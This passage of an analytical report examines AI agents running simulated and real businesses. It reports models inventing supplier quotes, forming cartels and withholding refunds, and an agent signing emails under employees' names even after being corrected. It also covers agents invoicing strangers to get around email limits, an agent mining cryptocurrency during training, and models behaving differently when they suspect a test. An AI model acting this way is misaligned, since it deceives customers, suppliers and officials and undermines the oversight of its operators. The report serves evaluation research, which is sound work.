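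This is closer to power-seeking than accumulating money is, because control over a rival's stock has several possible uses, such as raising prices, stopping the rival from selling a product or getting better terms in a later trade. Fable 5 also wrote that control was part of the attraction.

The evidence is still thin because the sale was profitable, so a model pursuing only the margin on each bottle would also have sold to the competitor. Talk about controlling a supply chain is also common in business writing. Accepting a lower price in return for an exclusive contract would have been stronger evidence. Futurism describes Opus 4.6 selling chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals who had run short, which exploited the shortage but created no lasting control. Opus 4.6 also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it months later. Misdirecting them raised their costs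 without earning the model any money, so it is the clearer case of instrumental behaviour.

### Whether misconduct pays

Opus 5 averaged a balance of $11,182 in the vending machine simulation when it had no competitors, so it had no deals with rivals to break. In the Arena, it finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200). Press reports often present the high scores as a reward for cheating. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), for example, attributed the $11,182 to lying and breaking deals in the July competition, which it said Opus 5 had won.

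Across models, solo scores do not rise with dishonesty. Astra has the highest score and never lied, according to Andon Labs. GPT-6 Sol lied and came second, $1,087 behind. That gap is about as large as the uncertainty in Astra's score alone, which the leaderboard gives as $1,074. Opus 5.5 also lied to suppliers and made less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not.

Astra's result shows that a model can reach the top score without lying, but it doesn't show that lying is useless. Astra may have scored highest because it is better at planning and negotiating, and it costs about eight times as much to run as GPT-6 Sol. A more capable model might earn more if it also lied.

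Comparisons between successive Claude models have the same problem. Opus 4.8 stopped lying to suppliers and earned much less than Opus 4.7, which had made $10,937. Honesty may explain part of the difference, since Opus 4.7 invented quotes and negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and often left its machine mostly empty. Opus 5.5 later made $1,947 less than Opus 5 in solo runs. Giving up cartels cannot explain that difference, because neither model had anyone to collude with.

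Individual lies can be profitable. If a model buys 100 sodas a week and an invented quote lowers the price from $1.35 to $1.00, it saves $35 a week, or about $1,800 over the year, which is a fifth of Opus 5.5's average final balance. This overstates the benefit if the supplier would have offered $1.00 to a customer who bargained honestly. To measure the benefit, an experimenter could intercept the model's emails, replace each invented quote with the real one and compare the final balances, much as Fish and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning.

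Withholding refunds was worth much less. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was about $108 per game, or 1.5% of Opus 5's earnings, and Sol still won.

The cartels did not clearly raise profits either. In the five games with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, Fable 5 started every cartel and finished last, while GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation. A firm that stays out of a cartel can profit from it by selling slightly below the agreed price. The three models in the July round made many agreements and ended with about $17,600 between them, compared with about $26,600 for the September models, which did not collude. The later models may have been better at running a business, but a working cartel should have raised the joint total, and there is no sign that the July cartels raised it much before someone broke them.

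### Few runs, one goal and no supervision

Most of these findings rest on four to six runs per model. Runs are expensive (one with Astra cost $810), and their results vary so much that the uncertainty around Opus 5's average is more than $2,000. To get firmer evidence on cartels, Andon Labs ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed a cartel in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. Even allowing for that, it wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

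A more basic objection is that a model told that only its bank balance counts may reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants to see how much money it can make by any means the simulation allows. Lying under those rules may not reveal much about how the model would treat real suppliers, just as bluffing in a board game does not reveal much about how a person treats theirs. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since Astra and GPT-6 Sol faced the same goal and only one of them lied. But adding a sentence that rules out false claims and price-fixing would be an easy way to test how persistent the behaviour is. Similar instructions have had mixed results elsewhere. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which TechRepublic cites, an explicit instruction against coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested, whereas El and Zou's instruction to stay truthful did not stop their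 trained models from embellishing.

The simulation also has nobody to enforce the rules. In the July round, a model could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nothing followed. Opus 4.8 seems to have been sensitive to enforcement. When it declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of a penalty, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics. A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty will probably behave worse once it learns that there is none. The Arena is therefore a fair test of how models run an unsupervised business, but a poor guide to how they would behave if managers responded to reports.

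### Simulation awareness

Simulation awareness is a model's stated or inferred recognition that its situation is simulated. It makes the results weaker evidence of how a model would behave in a real business, because a model that lies to a supplier it believes to be imaginary may not lie to a real one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was often aware of the simulation too.

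Awareness of being in a simulation affected the models' behaviour in different ways. Opus 4.8 sometimes took the simulation as permission, and at other times wondered what punishment the simulation's designers had programmed and became more careful. Fable 5 once rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

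Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If believing that nobody was real had removed all restraint, it should have committed the fraud as well. Andon Labs speculate that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm. Its developer may instead have trained it on more examples of refusing fraud than of refusing to join a cartel, which would produce the same pattern even if the model never considered detection.

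A model's remark about the simulation may not have caused its action. The remark may be an excuse for a decision the model would have made anyway, as Andon Labs suspects of much of Fable 5's reasoning. An experimenter could test this by making some runs look more realistic than others and comparing the rates of lying, or by removing the remark from the model's reasoning and letting the model continue. Models that run real shops provide another comparison, but their circumstances differ from the simulation in many other ways.

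### A company that grades its own test

Andon Labs designed the simulation, ran the models, decided what counted as misconduct and chose which examples to publish. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page takes its results from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it isn't independent confirmation. Andon Labs has also worked with Anthropic on a real vending business, which gives it relevant experience but also a relationship with one of the developers it evaluates, although its harshest reports are about Anthropic's models.

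Reporting the final balances takes little judgment, but describing the models' conduct takes more. Andon Labs give a clear rule for counting lies, and readers can compare the emails they publish with the prices the model actually paid. However, many of the claims rest on examples rather than rates, so it is hard to tell whether one model lied in half its negotiations and another in a few. Comparisons between models also depend on which kinds of deception are counted. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon Labs have seen lie to suppliers, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already misled its rivals about the price floor.

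The developers' own results are inconclusive here because they measure other behaviour. TechFeed notes that, days before the reports about the July round, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. This is compatible with the July results if Anthropic's evaluations seldom gave the model a year-long profit target and a supplier to bargain with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model never went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. That is consistent with Astra's clean record with suppliers, but staying within an authorised target is different from telling suppliers the truth.

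## Whether learned pricing and trading strategies work outside the market they were trained in

A firm that trains a pricing agent in simulation can rarely use its competitor's software, the real market or real customers. Once deployed, the agent may therefore meet a rival it did not train with, a market with different costs, timing or rules, and customers who do not buy according to the simulation's demand formula. Learned behaviour transfers if it persists through such changes.

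### A new rival

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested whether trained agents can collude with agents they had not trained with. They trained 250 pairs of Q-learners at each of eight cost levels, in a market like that of Calvano and colleagues but with 20 prices. The average profit index at each cost level was between 0.70 and 0.87. The researchers then froze the policies and paired agents from separate runs, a method known as cross-play. Although these runs differed only in their random numbers, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the agents played.

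The agents had overfitted to their training partners, meaning that their policies relied on details of one partner's behaviour that other rivals did not share. With 20 possible prices, a policy specifies a price for each of 400 states, but two agents that have settled on constant prices stay in only one of those states. The prices for the other states matter only after a disturbance, and they depend on chance events in each training run.

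Suppose two pairs of firms have each settled at a price of 1.8. After a price cut, both firms in the first pair drop to 1.5, then return to 1.8 once both have charged 1.5. The second pair does the same, but at 1.6. If a firm from the first pair then competes with one from the second, a price cut leads one to charge 1.5 and the other 1.6. Neither has learned to return to 1.8 from that combination, so they may end up at any price.

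Collusion recovered when the agents could keep updating their estimates, even without random exploration. The profit index returned to between about 0.65 and 0.88 for every combination of costs, but this again took a very long time.

Agents that saw only their own last price transferred much better. In markets with high costs, they earned well above the Nash level in training and almost exactly as much against agents they had not trained with. Their policies had only 20 entries, which left less room for overfitting. But these agents could not punish a rival's price cut. They kept charging high prices out of habit, with no way to enforce them, and a better rival could exploit this.

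A real firm would also choose which policy to deploy and how quickly to let it adapt. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) treated these choices as a game in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies, matched them with unfamiliar rivals for 10,000 periods and looked for combinations of choices that neither firm would want to change. When both firms had a unit cost of 1, one such combination was for both to choose policies that had colluded in training and let them adapt quickly. This led to profits about 70% of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level.

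Collusion was weaker when the agents started with pessimistic estimates of future profit. It did not last when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost firm did better with a competitive policy. Calvano and colleagues found high profits with even more unequal costs, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and settings. Luo and colleagues also found no credible threats (punishments that the punishing firm would want to carry out) between the pretrained policies.

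### Learning time in a real market

Whether firms can wait for collusion to develop depends on how often they change their prices. The table converts the numbers of periods in several experiments into calendar time.

| Periods | What happens by then | Price changes every 15 minutes | Hourly | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Luo and colleagues' test ends | 3.4 months | 14 months | 27 years |
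| 40,000 | Collusion can re-emerge between new partners in earlier studies | 14 months | 4.6 years | 110 years |
| 50,000 | Frick's faster algorithm can reach collusive prices | 17 months | 5.7 years | 137 years |
| 2 million | Typical Q-learners in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* settle | 57 years | 228 years | 5,500 years |

Waiting for an algorithm to learn is even less attractive because exploration reduces profits in the meantime. With Calvano and colleagues' main settings, a shop that changed its prices hourly would still choose about two-thirds of them at random after 11 years, and by then its products, costs and competitors would probably have changed.

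Offline training avoids most of this wait, but the firm then has to guess what its rival will do. Q-learning therefore seems unlikely to lead to collusion in ordinary retail markets unless firms change prices very often or use similar, simple policies. Trading agents can gather experience faster, and prompted language models can reach high prices without this training.

### A changed market

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* also gave agents a rival whose costs differed from those of their training partner. The profit index fell by 72% on average, and the firm with the lower costs kept most of the remaining gain. The researchers raised each product's quality along with its cost, so the profits available from competing or colluding stayed the same, and an agent only had to adjust to a different range of rival prices.

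Lillo and Macrì's selling agents coped with a change in price volatility, but each still faced the partner it had trained with. Tran and Yu found that trained language models can fail when only the currency changes.

The timing of price changes also affects the outcome. In most pricing experiments, firms change their prices at the same time. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) gave each firm its own random clock and varied how often the two firms changed prices together. Agents without memory reached high prices when they always moved together, but their profits were close to the Nash level when they moved independently.

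In a smaller version with only a high and a low price, Conjeaud and colleagues let the agents learn together for 100,000 updates and then made their timing independent. The agents soon charged the low price most of the time. An agent that tries the high price while its rival is still charging the low one earns little, so it returns to the low price before its rival can follow. This supports the "spontaneous coupling" explanation of high prices, which depends on agents raising their prices together.

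Agents that could see the rival's current price learned to collude even when the two firms never changed prices at the same time. Agents that saw only the average price since their own last change hardly colluded. All of these agents had trained with independent timing from the start, so the result shows that collusion can arise in such a market, but not that a policy learned elsewhere would work there.

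The same distinction applies to *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026), which simulates a market where four generators submit bids and an operator meets demand as cheaply as the power lines allow. When a line is full, cheap power cannot reach every location, so some generators face little competition. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained neural-network agents in 18 versions of this market, which varied in demand, costs, and whether line capacity was limited. Prices exceeded the competitive benchmark by much more when it was limited.

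Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three of the 18 cases for closer tests, partly because an agent in these cases could gain by deviating from its learned bids. They forced one generator to pursue its immediate profit. In two cases, its rivals bid lower, which reduced its profit, and then returned to their old bids, although one rival in the second case hardly reacted. In the third case, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou found no clear punishment, and they attribute the high prices to the network.

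When the agents were retrained with little memory and little regard for the future, the punishment disappeared, but the bids did not systematically fall. The agents in two cases had learned something like enforcement, but high prices did not clearly depend on it. A generator that buyers cannot replace can charge a high price even without collusion.

The market included power lines, but other parts of the setup were also less realistic. Demand and costs never changed within a case, and the network came from an earlier study that had designed it to allow strong collusion. During training, the part of the algorithm that evaluates each agent's bids could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share. Training took 100,000 rounds, equivalent to more than 11 years of hourly auctions. The study makes collusion in electricity markets more plausible, but it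 did not test the agents against new rivals or on a new network.

### Real customers and human decisions

Pricing software can work with real customers. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports A/B tests at an online retailer that compared algorithmic with manual pricing. The algorithm performed especially well in the company's major markets, and the company now uses it for most of the algorithmic pricing decisions in its sales campaigns. But the tests did not examine whether the software could coordinate with a competitor's.

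People can also disrupt a strategy that works between algorithms. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let an algorithm that colluded in self-play set their prices. Prices were initially higher with this option, but they fell in later games as participants overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The experiment may understate the risk, because firms might behave differently if they believed the software was profitable.

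### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must report price changes to a public database, which gives researchers unusually detailed field data. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these data to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour.

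Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the researchers looked for the largest break in each of four measures: how many times it changed prices per day, how quickly it responded to competitors, how its prices responded to crude oil prices, and how they responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software arrived.

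Stations that adopt new software may also have better managers or face different local conditions. To separate the effect of adoption from these differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did.

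An earlier working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), with the same title but partly different measures, gives results for two-station markets alone. Margins did not change when one station adopted algorithmic pricing but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted it. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. The researchers suggest that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

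The results fit this explanation, but they do not show that the software learned to punish. Matching a price cut can be the most profitable response, especially when both stations sell nearly the same fuel. A programmer could also have written a rule to match every cut immediately, which would make undercutting unprofitable without any learning. And because the researchers used response speed to identify adopters, some of the faster matching may come from how they selected the stations. This selection would not explain why stations matched cuts but not increases.

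The one-year delay is also hard to reconcile with the simulations. A station that changed its price ten times a day would set 3,650 prices in a year, whereas typical Q-learners need two million periods. The petrol software could have learned much faster, since vendors say they train it on past data first. But the delay may also have occurred because managers gave the software more freedom as they came to trust it, or because vendors changed its settings. A brand that introduced the software may have changed its general pricing policy too, which would affect the estimate of the software's effect.

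The evidence that margins rose is therefore stronger than the evidence about why they did. A forced price cut at one station would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers only had prices that the stations chose themselves.

### Shared vendors and shared data

Competing stations may also have bought the same software. Clark and Ershov say the team could not observe which product each station used, and Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A vendor that serves both stations in a market could raise margins by applying the same rules to both or pooling their data, even if neither station's software learned to respond to the other's. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software firms or petrol brands in the study.

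Melbourne's largest petrol retailers negotiated coordinated prices through Informed Sources, a private data-sharing platform used by six major retailers, and margins rose by about 30%. This finding comes from research on seven years of the platform's prices, presented by the economist David Byrne and reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*. The increase is not far below that in German markets where every station adopted pricing software, so the size of an increase cannot show whether software learned to coordinate.

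The best-known claims about housing also concern a shared vendor. In more than 20 US lawsuits filed in 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs alleged that landlords had used RealPage's software to coordinate higher rents. Another lawsuit made a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels and a different product. Even if the plaintiffs are right, these cases would show that competitors can coordinate through one company, not that separately trained agents learn to coordinate.

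Evidence from online retail has a different weakness. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) inferred that sellers used algorithms if their prices closely followed competitors' prices. It found that the relationship between this measure and price levels depended on consumers' search costs, which was consistent with its model of collusion in pricing and advertising. But the measure cannot separate learned coordination from other reasons prices move together, such as sellers having the same costs, using the same vendor or copying each other by hand.

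Records of which vendor each firm uses would help narrow down why margins rise. If margins rise only where competitors use the same vendor, shared rules or data are the more likely cause. If they rise just as much where competitors use different vendors, learned coordination becomes more plausible, though fixed price-matching rules could also produce this result.

### Evidence that would establish transfer

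To show that a pricing policy works outside its training market, researchers would have to follow that policy from simulation into a real market. Before deploying it, they could test it against software from independent developers, rivals with different costs, and people who set prices by hand. They would record whether it still kept prices high, how long any recovery took, and how much profit the firm lost in the meantime.

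A company could then introduce the policy on known dates in randomly chosen local markets. In some, the software would receive competitors' current prices, and in others it would not. If margins rose only where it received those prices, its response to competitors would be a likely cause. Short, randomly timed price cuts could then test whether forced deviations lead to punishment. For trading agents, the equivalent test would use randomly timed orders and records that identify each trader.

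Another useful test would be to track margins after a competitor switches to new pricing software. If the original policy depended on behaviour specific to the old software, margins should fall after the switch and recover only as the two systems adapt to each other. Margins should change little if the policy followed a simple matching rule and the new software also matched price cuts.

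## Whether language models behave the same way in real businesses

A firm can move a prompted language model from a simulated shop to a real one without retraining it, by connecting it to real money, staff and customers. So far, models running real businesses have failed mostly because they were easily fooled or made mistakes, whereas several models in Andon Labs' simulations invented supplier quotes or formed cartels. Exceptions include an agent that posed as a member of staff and another that invoiced strangers for work it had not done. The real and simulated businesses also differ in many other ways, so the contrast does not show that models behave better when the business is real.

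### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The prompt for the model, nicknamed Claudius, included an instruction to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The customers and products were real, but Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesalers without telling it.

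The shop lost money. The steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Staff talked it into giving out discount codes and free items. When one employee pointed out that almost all customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but brought them back within days.

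Claudius also made false statements, but they do not look like deception for profit. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, which could only cost the shop money. It claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and later described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Neither claim helped it sell anything or get a better price.

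Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a more successful business in which weekly losses became rare. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop, which expanded to New York and London. The agent, called Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and keep records of customers and orders, and its instructions required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

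A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, and gives more credit to the procedures. The newer models may have helped too, but customers had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the improvement does not measure how much better the models had become.

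Most of the remaining failures were naive. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Wall Street Journal reporters also tested the system, and according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

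Anthropic suspects that many of these problems stem from training the models to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. A model with this weakness can break the law or bankrupt a shop without acting strategically, and it is unlikely to overcharge customers who complain.

### False statements that please customers

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Its *Safety Report* (2025) covers six language models and more than 500 users. The machines had taken just over $14,000 in total, and none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from Andon Labs.

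One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. The same model agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. In another case, customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to offer them MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human had to approve the purchase.

Some of the agents' false statements are harder to dismiss as errors. An Andon Labs founder asked one agent who set its prices. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, described a pricing team that did not exist. When he asked for names, it noted in its reasoning that it had none, then invented four. It also made up a safety inspection report, with findings and a link, after noting in its reasoning that it did not have the file.

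These cases meet the standard Andon Labs later used to identify lies in its simulations, because the model's reasoning shows it was inventing the information. The evidence that GPT-5 lied is weaker. It claimed to use a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and after an Andon Labs employee accused it of lying, it kept describing the tool and invented a name and inputs for it. GPT-5 may have been lying or elaborating on its own mistake.

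Andon Labs found that in practically all of the deception, an agent made something up to satisfy the person asking. Inventing a pricing team, for example, reassures a customer but doesn't directly earn anything. The lies in Vending-Bench 2, however, clearly served profit. Opus 5.5 invented lower prices to get a discount from a supplier.

The agents' attempts to gain power also stayed within what a growing business would need. They looked for new markets and more customers, but Andon Labs saw none refuse maintenance or shutdown. One chief-executive agent wrote about its "empire" but took no action to match. This is reassuring about those machines, but none of their agents was in a position to control a competitor's supplies, as Fable 5 planned to do in the Arena.

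### A shop and a café

Andon Labs then gave agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers. The shop has made sales but no profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.

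Luna's most discussed decision was to recommend dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. TechFeed reports that Luna had written an attendance policy, forgotten it and recorded only six of the late arrivals. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider the worker's position. Humans then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An agent concerned only with maximising profit would probably have acted months earlier.

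When hiring, Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse candidates and "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Withholding the fact therefore helped the shop keep applicants interested. It counts as deception if applicants would otherwise assume that they were dealing with a person, as most people reading an ordinary job listing probably would.

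The clearest case of deception comes from the café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm. Its agent, Mona, negotiated with suppliers, hired two baristas and managed purchasing. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same thing under another colleague's name.

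Mona used the false name to get faster approval, so this was instrumental deception of real officials. The deception continued after an explicit correction, although Mona could have forgotten the correction, as it forgot its own attendance policy. The report does not specify how much time passed between the two incidents or whether the correction was still in the text available to Mona.

The café took in revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, but Mona wasted some of it on emergency deliveries and on 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Two deals owed much to novelty or publicity: a customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after it. These deals made up more than a quarter of the revenue, if the total includes them.

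### Seven models with $300 each

The agents had more freedom in a 2026 trial by Bottleneck Labs, a company that runs experiments with autonomous businesses. The company gave each of seven models $300, a computer, an email address, a bank account and a way to bill customers. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), it told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now" and gave them 72 hours.

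Qwen 3.8, a model from Alibaba, built a service that checked publicly available code. It sent free reports to the code's owners and tried to sell them more detailed ones. When email providers limited or blocked its messages, it switched to invoices, because the payment company Stripe would email those itself. It sent 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing. Grok 4.5 used the same workaround to bill another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices before anyone paid.

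An invoice implies that the recipient owes money, so these invoices could have deceived people whatever Qwen intended. Its reasoning suggests that it chose them mainly to get around the email limits. It considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then concluded that this was a "legitimate sales action" because the recipients had already received a free report. To test whether the invoices were also meant to make people think they owed money, an experimenter could restore Qwen's email access and see whether it kept sending them. If it went back to advertising, it had probably sent the invoices to get around the limits.

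The spam also caused harm. Grok sent unsolicited offers of a CV service to people who had posted in a job-seekers' thread, and one of them complained publicly of receiving about three emails a day. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total, but their only revenue was $5 that Grok paid itself. Most of the agents chose to spend the majority of their time paused. GPT-5.6 Sol sent only 20 sales messages before trying another approach.

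This was a company's own small trial, which nobody has independently replicated, and a single run of Qwen accounts for more than 99% of the invoiced amount. A second run might have produced no invoices. The instruction also asked for as much money as possible, immediately, and did not mention customers or the law. The trial shows that a model can bill real strangers for work it has not done when it has the tools and nobody checks its actions first, but it provides almost no information about how often this would happen in a business with normal instructions and controls.

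### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Another report of misconduct outside a simulated economy concerns ROME, an Alibaba agent that writes code and uses software tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' technical report, confirms that the agent used computing resources to mine cryptocurrency during training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting, but the alerts recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was running code. Its logs showed that it had started the actions that caused the traffic. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

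The assigned tasks did not include or require this behaviour, and they were not economic tasks. ROME trained mainly on programming problems, and the developers scored its solutions with automated tests. Its training data also included a mock online shop, but there the agent had to buy the right product. The incident therefore shows that an agent can take harmful, unrequested actions during RL, but not that a profit reward taught ROME to seek money.

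The developers call the mining an instrumental side effect of RL. It would be instrumental only if it helped the agent earn reward later, for example by paying for more computing power. The paper does not report that the agent spent any proceeds, and mining would have used processing power that the agent might have needed for its tasks. The model may instead have reproduced commands from training text about compromised servers.

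The paper also leaves out which tasks the agent was working on and how often it mined. If episodes with mining earned more reward than comparable ones without it, training could have reinforced mining. The developers could also run the pre-RL model on the same tasks. If it mined just as often, RL would not be the cause.

### Differences between the simulated and real businesses

Unlike the models in the Arena, Claudius had no rival firms with which to form a cartel, so the absence of cartels from Project Vend is no evidence that Claude would refuse to join one in a real market. Claudius also had little opportunity to cheat suppliers, because Andon Labs played them in the first phase and a human had to approve purchases in the second.

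| Setting | Instruction | Other parties | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and the Arena | Maximise the final balance | Simulated customers and suppliers; rival models in the Arena | None during the run |
| Project Vend | Make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | Real customers; simulated suppliers in phase one | Approval of purchases |
| Andon Labs' San Francisco shop | Open a shop and make a profit | Real staff, customers and suppliers | Review of the dismissal |
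| Bottleneck Labs' trial | Make as much money as possible | Strangers contacted by email | Intervention after complaints |

Human customers push back in ways that simulated ones do not. They can bargain, lie, complain in public or ask the same question until the agent gives in. This makes gullibility more visible in real businesses. It may also reduce some misconduct, because an agent that tends to please the person it is talking to may be more likely to pay a refund. The simulated customers whose refund emails Opus 5 ignored could not push back in these ways. But Anthropic's staff were unusual customers who set out to trick the agent, and ordinary shoppers would probably have exposed fewer of its weaknesses.

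Legal exposure and supervision are hard to separate. An agent cannot go to prison or pay damages, so the legal risk falls on the people who deploy it, who therefore have reason to intervene. Andon Labs formally employs the workers at its shop and café, partly so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. Its staff also stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing algorithms, which had nothing to do with vending machines. Such supervision reduces the harm an agent does without changing what it tries to do. A fair comparison with a simulation would count the actions that humans blocked as well as those that took effect.

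The models differed too. Project Vend used Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5, while most of the misconduct in Vending-Bench comes from later models, starting with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics when it declined to collude in a simulation, so its honesty in a real shop may have had little to do with the shop being real. Even the San Francisco shop is hard to compare with the simulations, because The Next Web reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed reports that it was Opus 4.8.

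A model running a real business also may not believe that the business is real. Claudius noticed that it was using Slack although its instructions had mentioned email. Conversely, *On Running a Real Business*, a page from the San Francisco shop's website written in Luna's voice, treats the shop and its employees as real. This is weak evidence of what the model believed, since a model writing for a shop's website would present the shop as real whether or not it believed that.

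### How awareness could bias a test

A model that thinks its customers are simulated may behave worse than it would in a real business, as Fable 5's remark about skipping a payment suggested. But a model may also behave better than usual if it suspects that someone is testing its honesty, and the tests would then miss misconduct that appears after deployment.

Believing that a simulation is a game and believing that it is an honesty test can bias a model's results in opposite directions. Suppose a model invents supplier quotes in 10% of the negotiations it thinks are real, 30% of those it thinks are a harmless game and 2% of those it thinks are an honesty test. If it treats half of the simulated negotiations as real and half as a game, the experimenter will measure a rate of 20%, twice the rate in real negotiations. If it treats the second half as honesty tests instead, the measured rate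 will be 6%. If it treats two-sevenths as games and five-sevenths as honesty tests, the biases will cancel and the experimenter will measure the correct 10%, even though the model thought none of the negotiations were real.

The evidence from the real businesses does not show which bias is larger. Mona's false names show that deception can occur outside a simulation, but nobody has published how often the same model lies in matched real and simulated negotiations. Andon Labs anticipated part of the problem in its 2025 report, writing that it might move its agents to less adversarial settings if models became aware of how unusual their situation was.

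### An experiment to separate the two effects

An experimenter could give one model a set of supplier negotiations with the same goal, price history and incentive to invent a quote. The experimenter would tell the model that the supplier is either a real wholesaler or a computer program, and would either tell it that its developer is assessing the honesty of its emails or say nothing about assessment. The four combinations would be assigned at random.

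If the model lied more when it thought the supplier was a program and nobody had mentioned an assessment, its awareness of the simulation would be raising the measured rate of misconduct. If mentioning the assessment made it lie less to suppliers it thought were real, its awareness of being tested would be lowering that rate. Both effects could occur. Detecting a rise in the lying rate from 10% to 20% with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 200 independent negotiations in each condition. That is far more than the handful of year-long runs behind most Vending-Bench findings, but a single negotiation takes much less computation than a simulated year.

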